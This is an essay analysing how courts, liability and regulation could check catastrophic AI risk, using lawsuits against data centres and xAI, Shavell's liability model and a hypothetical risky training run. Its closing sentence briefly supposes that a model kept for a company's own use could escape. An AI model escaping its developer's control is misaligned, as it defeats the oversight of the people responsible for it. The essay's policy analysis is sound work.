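Opponents of data centres have brought or threatened lawsuits without relying on a new constitutional right. In August 2025 a Virginia judge cancelled the rezoning for the Prince William Digital Gateway, which would have been one of the largest groups of data centres in the world, because the county had not given proper notice of a public hearing. The developers appealed. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue Elon Musk's company xAI for running gas turbines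 without permits at its data centre in Memphis.

A British case closely resembles Sabs's story. Campaigners sought judicial review after ministers approved a large data centre at Iver, west of London. In January 2026 the government conceded that it had not properly considered whether the project needed an environmental assessment. As in the story, an official body had skipped a step, and the developer faced a new decision. But the campaigners were concerned about electricity and carbon emissions, not human extinction from AI.

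Sabs was therefore right that people would sue to delay AI infrastructure, but a right not to die by AGI would add little to what they can already do. A claim about noise, water or a missing notice is much easier to prove than a claim about extinction. The residents' real motives hardly matter to the judge, who only has to decide whether officials followed the rules.

Developers can also use the cost of litigation as leverage. In September 2025 Saline Township, in rural Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a huge data centre. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks and let the project go ahead, partly because it feared the cost of losing.

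### When developers claim rights against safety rules

A California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech by forcing it to speak. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a federal judge refused to block the law, and xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in July 2026.

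LASST, the nonprofit that sought strict liability for pathogen research, and 28 scholars and groups filed a brief supporting California. They compare the summary to the ingredient list on a food package. American courts usually let governments require such labels if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is not excessive. They add that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business.

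AB 2013 does not concern catastrophic risk, but the Ninth Circuit's reasoning could affect SB 53, the California law that requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. SB 53 may be harder to defend than AB 2013, because a list of datasets is factual, whereas a company's view of its own catastrophic risks is partly opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material, holding that it forced companies to give opinions on a controversial subject. An AI developer could make the same argument against having to report on whether its model might help a terrorist. California could reply that experts can test a model's ability to help make a weapon, while people disagree about what is harmful to children partly because they have different values. This distinction seems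 sound, but no appeals court has yet drawn it.

xAI has had more success in Colorado, where a 2024 law tries to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. The company sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) summarises its arguments. xAI says that the law is unconstitutionally vague, that it regulates development in other states, and that it would force the company to change how it trains its chatbot, Grok. The US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. On 27 April a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.

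xAI obtained a delay in eighteen days, before the judge had decided whether the law was constitutional. Critics accuse campaigners of using lawsuits in the same way. The right to free speech is at least as open-ended as a right to safety, and American judges enforce it far more readily, so developers start with an advantage.

#### A right to compute

Some legislators want to give developers more rights. In 2025 Montana, whose constitution supplied the environmental right in Held v Montana, enacted a right to compute. The state may now restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A cap on the computation used to train a model would be an obvious target for a legal challenge. Montana could argue that preventing mass death is a compelling interest, but it would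 also have to show that no milder restriction would work, which is very hard when nobody knows how much computation is dangerous.

The law is in force, but it restrains only Montana's own authorities and would affect few frontier developers, and a later legislature could repeal it. New Hampshire legislators have proposed adding a similar right to the state constitution, where an ordinary statute could not override it.

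#### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Customers can also use competition law to challenge attempts to slow AI development. On 18 September 2026, paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the plaintiffs consider public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders to be part of an illegal agreement between competitors. Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The case is at an early stage.

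If the subscribers have only the public statements, their case looks weak. The US Supreme Court held in 2007 that a claimant must allege facts suggesting that competitors agreed, not just that they behaved alike. Companies may also lawfully ask the government to regulate them, even if the regulation would reduce competition.

A real agreement to pause would be much more vulnerable under competition law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on a case about a rule that stopped American engineers from competing on price. Their professional society said that competition would lead to cheap and unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed among themselves to stop training larger models could expect a similar ruling, however sincere their fear of a catastrophe. By discouraging voluntary agreements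 between developers, competition law rather perversely gives those who fear AI more reason to seek a court order.

### Which filters would keep out abuse?

Stricter rules on standing, the most familiar response to weak lawsuits, would probably exclude the wrong people. Someone who lives beside a proposed chip factory can easily show a personal stake. An organisation that sincerely fears human extinction usually cannot, because its members face the same danger as everyone else. A strict rule would therefore admit the residents in Sabs's story and reject the people with the strongest interest in the question those residents raised.

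Filing deadlines are fairer because they treat all claimants alike. Opponents of a federal project in the United States generally have six years to sue, while objectors to an English planning decision have six weeks. In December 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would cut the American limit to 150 days for many projects. This would give developers certainty sooner but would not prevent most lawsuits. The Breakthrough Institute found that the first challenge typically came less than six months after approval, so many opponents would only have to file a little earlier.

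Most of the delay comes after someone has sued. The Philippine rules require a court to decide a kalikasan case within sixty days, but the period starts only once the case is ready for decision. The judges in the Golden Rice case first had to hear the experts, and they ruled eighteen months after the campaigners sued. Britain has tried to shorten the start of the process. Since 2025, opponents of major infrastructure have had fewer chances to ask for permission to bring a case, and only one if a judge finds their claim totally without merit. Because that last restriction depends on the merit of the claim, it should do little harm to people with a serious argument.

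Courts can also require people to take their complaint to the regulator first. According to Inquirer's *CA stops commercial growing of GMO crops*, the Philippine judges called this requirement "unreasonable" in the Golden Rice case because the public interest was so strong. Yet the campaigners had been raising objections with the agriculture department for years. If the department had been required to answer them properly, it might have corrected the committee in Isabela before the case reached a judge.

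#### A threshold of evidence

The most useful filter is probably the German court's demand, in the collider case, for a coherent account of how the disaster would happen. The residents in Sabs's story would have to explain how chips from that factory could lead to human extinction. They would also have to explain why stopping the factory would prevent it, and they would struggle to do so because other factories could supply the same chips.

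But this filter alone might not have saved Golden Rice. Genes spread from modified crops to neighbouring plants, so the campaigners could give a coherent account of contamination, but they could not show that it would be a disaster. A right to protection from catastrophic risk should therefore require evidence about the size of the harm as well as its cause. That would keep out nearly all disputes about roads, wind turbines and vegetables. Some claimants who invoke extinction would still get through, because extinction is as large as a harm can be, so judges would still need to examine the causal account closely.

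However, a higher threshold favours claimants who can afford experts, and it could lead a court to reject a justified warning in a new field where few scientists are independent of the industry. Under Posner's formula and Judge Ryan's opinion in the Illinois toxic waste case, the required probability would fall as the harm grows. A judge can combine this sliding scale with a higher threshold by first asking for a credible mechanism and then adjusting the required probability. Without the first step, a claimant could avoid giving evidence by describing a large enough disaster.

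#### Remedies that let work continue

A judge who finds a mistake does not have to stop the project. American courts sometimes leave an approval in place while the agency corrects its study, and the Supreme Court encouraged this in the Seven County case. The Philippine judges could have given officials six months to set up monitoring while farmers kept growing a limited amount of Golden Rice. Under this approach, people who only want to delay a project would have little reason to bring a weak claim.

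A study that arrives after the release is a poor remedy for a serious and irreversible danger, because nobody can recall a virus that has escaped or a model whose weights are on the internet. The same worry prompted the lawsuit over bacteria on potatoes.

Judges could let developers take reversible steps while officials complete a study, and block only the irreversible ones until it is done. Building a chip factory or a data centre creates no immediate danger of extinction, so construction could continue. Developers would have to wait before releasing an engineered organism or publishing a model's weights. This approach would have protected the developer in Sabs's story from a five-year delay, but it also lets developers spend so much that a judge becomes reluctant to stop them later. Developers also risk losing the money they spend, as the owners of Mülheim-Kärlich discovered. A court that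 lets construction continue should at least say in advance that money already spent will not count in the developer's favour.

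## How do the routes compare on the same case?

Suppose a company in California plans to start training a new AI model in a month, and the training will take four months. Its own assessors think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will contribute to a million deaths, most likely by helping someone make a pathogen. An employee leaks their report. The company is worth $50 billion and would lose $1 billion if it had to wait while outsiders checked the danger.

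A 0.1% chance of a million deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, the possible harm is $10 trillion and the expected harm is $10 billion. But a judge who asks whether the harm is likely will say no, because there is a 99.9% chance that it never happens.

The table shows what each route offers someone who wants to prevent the harm. For the rights-based claim, the company is assumed to be in a European country, because the American constitution would give a claimant very little help.

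| | Rights-based claim | Judicial review | Tort and nuisance | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | A person who counts as a victim, or possibly an association | Anyone with standing to challenge an official decision | Before the harm, mainly the attorney general; afterwards, victims and their families | The agency |
| When | Once the state knows, or should know, of the danger | After an official decision or a missed legal duty | Before training if the threat is serious enough; otherwise after the harm | Before training, if the law requires notice or a licence |
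| What they must prove | A real and imminent risk, and a poor response by the state | A legal error | Before the harm, a serious threat; afterwards, usually carelessness and causation | A broken rule; under a licensing system, the company must prove safety instead |
| Who judges the science | Mostly the state's own experts | The agency, with a light check by the judge | A judge for an injunction, usually a jury for damages | The agency's staff |
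| Possible result | A new law, plan or monitoring system | A new decision or study, sometimes with a halt until then | A halt or safeguards; afterwards, damages up to the company's assets | Conditions, fines or refusal of a licence |
| Likely time | Usually several years | One to two years, or weeks for a temporary halt | Weeks for a preliminary injunction, years for damages | Days to months, once the rules exist |

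### Before and after the training run

If the law required a licence to train such a model, an official could refuse one even if nobody had been harmed or lost money. California has no such system. Under SB 53, the attorney general could fine the company for breaking its own safety framework, but the company would not be breaking it if the framework allows a 1 in 1,000 risk. The EU has more power over a company that intends to sell its model there. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the AI Act's computing threshold, so officials could start asking questions before the training ends.

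Judicial review requires an official decision, and nobody needs permission to train a model in California. Opponents could challenge a federal permit for the company's power supply, but they would probably lose under the Seven County ruling. A licensing system would help opponents as well as the regulator, because they could challenge a licence that ignored the leaked report, much as campaigners stopped the bacteria trial because NIH had neglected a danger it had identified.

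The attorney general could seek an injunction against a public nuisance without showing a personal loss. If the judge used Posner's formula and weighed the $10 billion of expected harm against the company's $1 billion, a 10% chance of winning at trial would be enough. A resident who sued over their own risk of death would have a much weaker case. If the 1,000 expected deaths were spread evenly across the world's 8 billion people, the resident's chance of being killed would be 1 in 8 million, an expected harm of $1.25 at $10 million a life. A federal judge who followed Winter would probably deny both of them an injunction.

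In Europe, the leaked report would be good evidence that the government knew of the danger, if someone had sent it there. Claimants would still have to explain why a danger to everyone made them victims. The German climate claimants won in about a year because they could go straight to the Constitutional Court, but the first applicants in Cannavacciuolo complained to Strasbourg in 2014 and won in 2025. After a wait that long, the model would be obsolete. A rights-based claim could still be worth bringing against a government that had no rules for such models, since a victory would affect later models.

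If the million people died, their families would have strong evidence of negligence. Under Learned Hand's formula, the company should have taken any precaution that would have removed the risk and cost less than $10 billion, and it knew from its own report how large the risk was. The families would also have to prove that this model had helped to make the pathogen. If they succeeded and somehow collected the company's entire former value, they would receive $50,000 for each death.

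### Who knows, who can pay and who would sue

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1983) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a danger better: whether the company or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while major hazards to health and the environment need direct regulation.

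A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the mathematics. A company that cares only about money chooses its precautions to minimise

cost of precautions + *p* × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*),

where *p* is the chance of an accident, *q* is the chance that the victims sue, *h* is the harm and *y* is the company's assets. For the invented company, *p* is 1 in 1,000, *h* is $10 trillion and *y* is $50 billion. If *q* is one half, because a pathogen's origin is hard to trace, the company's expected liability is $25 million. The expected harm to society is 400 times as large. A safeguard that cost $100 million and halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the company only $12.5 million in expected liability, so liability alone would not persuade the company to buy it. Real executives have other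 reasons to avoid killing a million people, but they also have competitors.

Regulation can make a company take care even if it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, but how well this works depends on what the regulator knows. In Shavell's model, the regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. The safer companies then spend too much on precautions and the more dangerous ones too little. A law that made developers hand over their risk assessments would reduce this problem. The regulator may also know of dangers that the companies don't, such as a terrorist group looking for help with a pathogen. Companies that underestimate such a danger take even less care under liability, and a regulatory standard can correct for this.

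AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that state attorneys general, like judges, may lack the specialised knowledge to oversee complex AI systems, and that qualified independent auditors are scarce. But an agency could hire people with this knowledge permanently, while a judge may see only one such case in a career.

Liability usually costs less to run when accidents are rare, because nobody goes to court unless one happens. A regulator has to check every developer, including those that would never have hurt anyone. But so few companies train frontier models that the cost of checking them would be tiny compared with $10 billion of expected harm.

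Shavell generally favours using both regulation and liability. The regulator can then set a lower standard, because the threat of liability makes the more dangerous companies go beyond it. But in his model, if a company has few enough assets or is unlikely enough to be sued, as seems to be the case here, liability doesn't push anyone beyond the standard, and regulation alone does just as well.

That exception applies to the million deaths, but liability could still make the company more careful about smaller accidents. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024) would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one, but they want tort law as a supplement. They point out that courts treat a breach of safety rules as strong evidence of negligence, which gives a company another reason to obey rules that an agency struggles to check. They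 also think an industry would find it harder to influence judges in many states than to influence a single agency. Weil's punitive damages could make the company more careful about the catastrophe, if a court accepted a figure for the catastrophe's probability.

#### Adding rights to the comparison

Shavell's four factors also help to explain rights-based claims, which he does not consider. The claimant usually knows less about the risk than either the company or the state. But under Cannavacciuolo, a court can fault a state for failing to investigate, so a successful claim can make the state find out more. The company's assets don't matter, because the claimant wants the state to act rather than to pay. The claimant doesn't have to trace a pathogen back to a model, but the rules on who counts as a victim may prevent anyone from suing. The cost of one long case is small if it leads to rules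 for a whole industry.

The routes also differ in how far they can make a government regulate. These factors don't capture that difference because Shavell assumes a regulator that always tries to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions. A real government may have no regulator, or one that ignores the danger, and damages against the company do little to change that. A court can require the government to create some rules if a rights-based claim succeeds, and on judicial review it can require an existing agency to follow the rules it has. Neither of these is a good way to stop a training run that starts next month.

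### Are courts too slow for AI?

Law professor Wilf-Townsend argues in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026) that courts have decided the big legal questions about AI too slowly to guide the industry. He cites a count of 105 copyright lawsuits against AI companies. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and by May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 entries in the court record but was still far from a trial decision. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. Over roughly the same period, the *Times* case went from entry 1,082, about some of Microsoft's records, to entry 1,266, about questioning an expert.

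Delay can also change who wins. Wilf-Townsend thinks a judge will find it very hard to rule that training on copyrighted text is illegal now that so much money depends on it. He notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend more on AI in 2026 than Argentina's annual GDP. The only copyright ruling that had led to major liability for an AI company, in Bartz v Anthropic, concerned pirated books and did not hold training itself illegal. In the invented case, the company would have an expensive data centre before training and perhaps millions of customers afterwards, so a claimant who waited would face a more reluctant judge.

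Wilf-Townsend's evidence comes mostly from copyright disputes, where no disaster is imminent. Courts can move faster when they have to, and he mentions that Anthropic quickly won a preliminary injunction against the Department of Defense, which had labelled it a supply chain risk. Speed also depends on the judge. Authors brought the Bartz case in August 2024, and a year later Judge William Alsup refused to postpone the trial. According to Levy (2025), in *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial*, Anthropic accused Alsup of hurrying because he planned to stop hearing cases by the end of the year, which he denied. The company soon settled for $1.5 billion. Even that pace would be too slow to stop a four-month training run, so the claimant would need an order within weeks.

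A judge who has to decide that quickly will probably prefer a modest order. Chambers advises that claimants against AI companies may find it easier to get an order requiring guardrails or the preservation of evidence than a broad order to stop training. Preserving the company's risk assessments and records would not prevent the deaths, but it would help a regulator or a later claimant.

A lawsuit can also change what a company does before any judgment. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that tort cases can take years or even decades, but note that the threat of a long case and an expensive settlement can make companies more careful. In November 2025, while Megan Garcia's case was pending, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It cited news reports and questions from regulators, so the lawsuit was at most one of several causes. OpenAI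 announced a pause in training after Florida requested an injunction, but the company had just had several embarrassing security incidents and may have wanted to pause anyway.

As Ramakrishnan fears, the invented company might instead respond by telling its assessors never to write down a probability again.

Wilf-Townsend suggests that legislators use clear rules, agency enforcement and competent outside auditors, or change court procedure so that cases finish sooner. He also warns that delay can hurt AI companies as well as help them. A hospital that can't tell whether it would be liable for an AI system's mistakes may decide not to use one.

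### When everything affects everything else

The legal philosopher Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, also thought courts were too slow for some tasks, such as setting every price in an economy. But he saw a deeper difficulty in problems he called polycentric, which he compared to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. If a court raised the price of aluminium, it would change the demand for steel, plastics and wood. A larger increase would affect a different set of people, and the court could not hear from everyone affected.

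In one of his examples, a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at a particular crossing. The railway has many similar crossings, and building underpasses at all of them might kill more people, in blasting accidents for instance, than it would save. The judge sees only the injured person and the railway, so nobody raises the problem.

A court that stopped the hypothetical training run could make a similar mistake. The company might rent its idle chips to a less careful rival, or use them to run many more copies of an existing model. Scientists who would have used the new model to design vaccines would lose it, and they would not be parties to the case. But Fuller accepted that almost every case is polycentric to some extent, and that the question is how much. Pausing one training run for three months would affect far fewer people than the freeze on five companies that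 the nonprofits are seeking in San Francisco.

Judges can avoid much of the difficulty by ordering someone else to make a plan. Fuller thought polycentric problems were better left to managers or to agreements between the people affected. An order to plan gives the problem back to a manager, much as the Urgenda judges left the choice of climate measures to politicians. Judges need even less knowledge to order a company to disclose a danger or have outsiders assess it, because they only have to check that the company has done so.

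In the invented case, however, the company has already assessed the danger and decided to go ahead, and it could do the same after a second assessment. AI Frontiers warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork without making anyone safer. An independent assessment would be most useful if the company had to send it to an agency that could stop the training. Otherwise the judge would eventually have to decide whether a 1 in 1,000 risk was acceptable, which the order was meant to avoid.

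### If the work moves abroad

Claims Journal reported that the Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale because it fears losing ground to China. The same fear would come up in any lawsuit to stop the hypothetical training run. The effect of a court order stopping the run would depend on how people elsewhere responded.

Suppose the judge stops the training, and there is a 50% chance that this leads a foreign company to train a similar model. If the foreign model is equally dangerous, it adds 500 expected deaths, so the order still prevents a net 500 of the original 1,000. If the foreign model is three times as dangerous, it adds 1,500, so the order results in 500 more expected deaths than allowing the training. The two effects cancel out if the foreign model is twice as dangerous.

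This calculation should include only the extra risk. If the foreign company would have trained its model regardless of what a California judge decided, that model doesn't justify allowing a second dangerous one, unless the second would help defend people against the first. Delay also has some value if safety researchers use the time well.

The company could not necessarily escape an injunction by moving its computers, because an injunction binds it wherever it works. In 1952, the US Supreme Court let an American court act against a Texan who was selling counterfeit Bulova watches in Mexico. The Californian business statute has a shorter reach. In Sullivan v Oracle (2011), the state's Supreme Court refused to apply it to overtime that residents of other states had worked outside California. A judge could similarly refuse to apply it to a model trained in Texas or Abu Dhabi, although the company's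 managers might have made the important decisions in California.

Liability can move dangerous work to other companies as well. In 1990 Congress effectively removed the limits on what shipowners would have to pay for oil spills. Shell and Elf Aquitaine responded by announcing they would cut back shipments to the United States in vessels they owned or managed, which left more of the business to others. If the work goes to companies with fewer assets, Shavell's formula predicts that they will take less care.

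Each country also has too little reason to act alone. If the million deaths fell evenly across the world, about 0.5% of the victims would be Californians. The expected harm would be roughly $50 million for Californians and a little over $400 million for all Americans. Both figures are below the $1 billion the delay would cost the company, so a judge who counted only American lives would let the training continue. The order makes sense only if the judge also counts foreigners, who can't vote in California and would probably struggle to sue there.

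A rule about what companies may sell is harder to avoid than a rule about where they may work. The EU's AI Act applies to any general-purpose model that a company puts on the European market, wherever the company trained it. AI Frontiers notes that companies build AI products for national and often global markets, so leaving a large market would be expensive. But the Act gives the EU little control over a model that a company keeps for its own use, which could still escape or be stolen.
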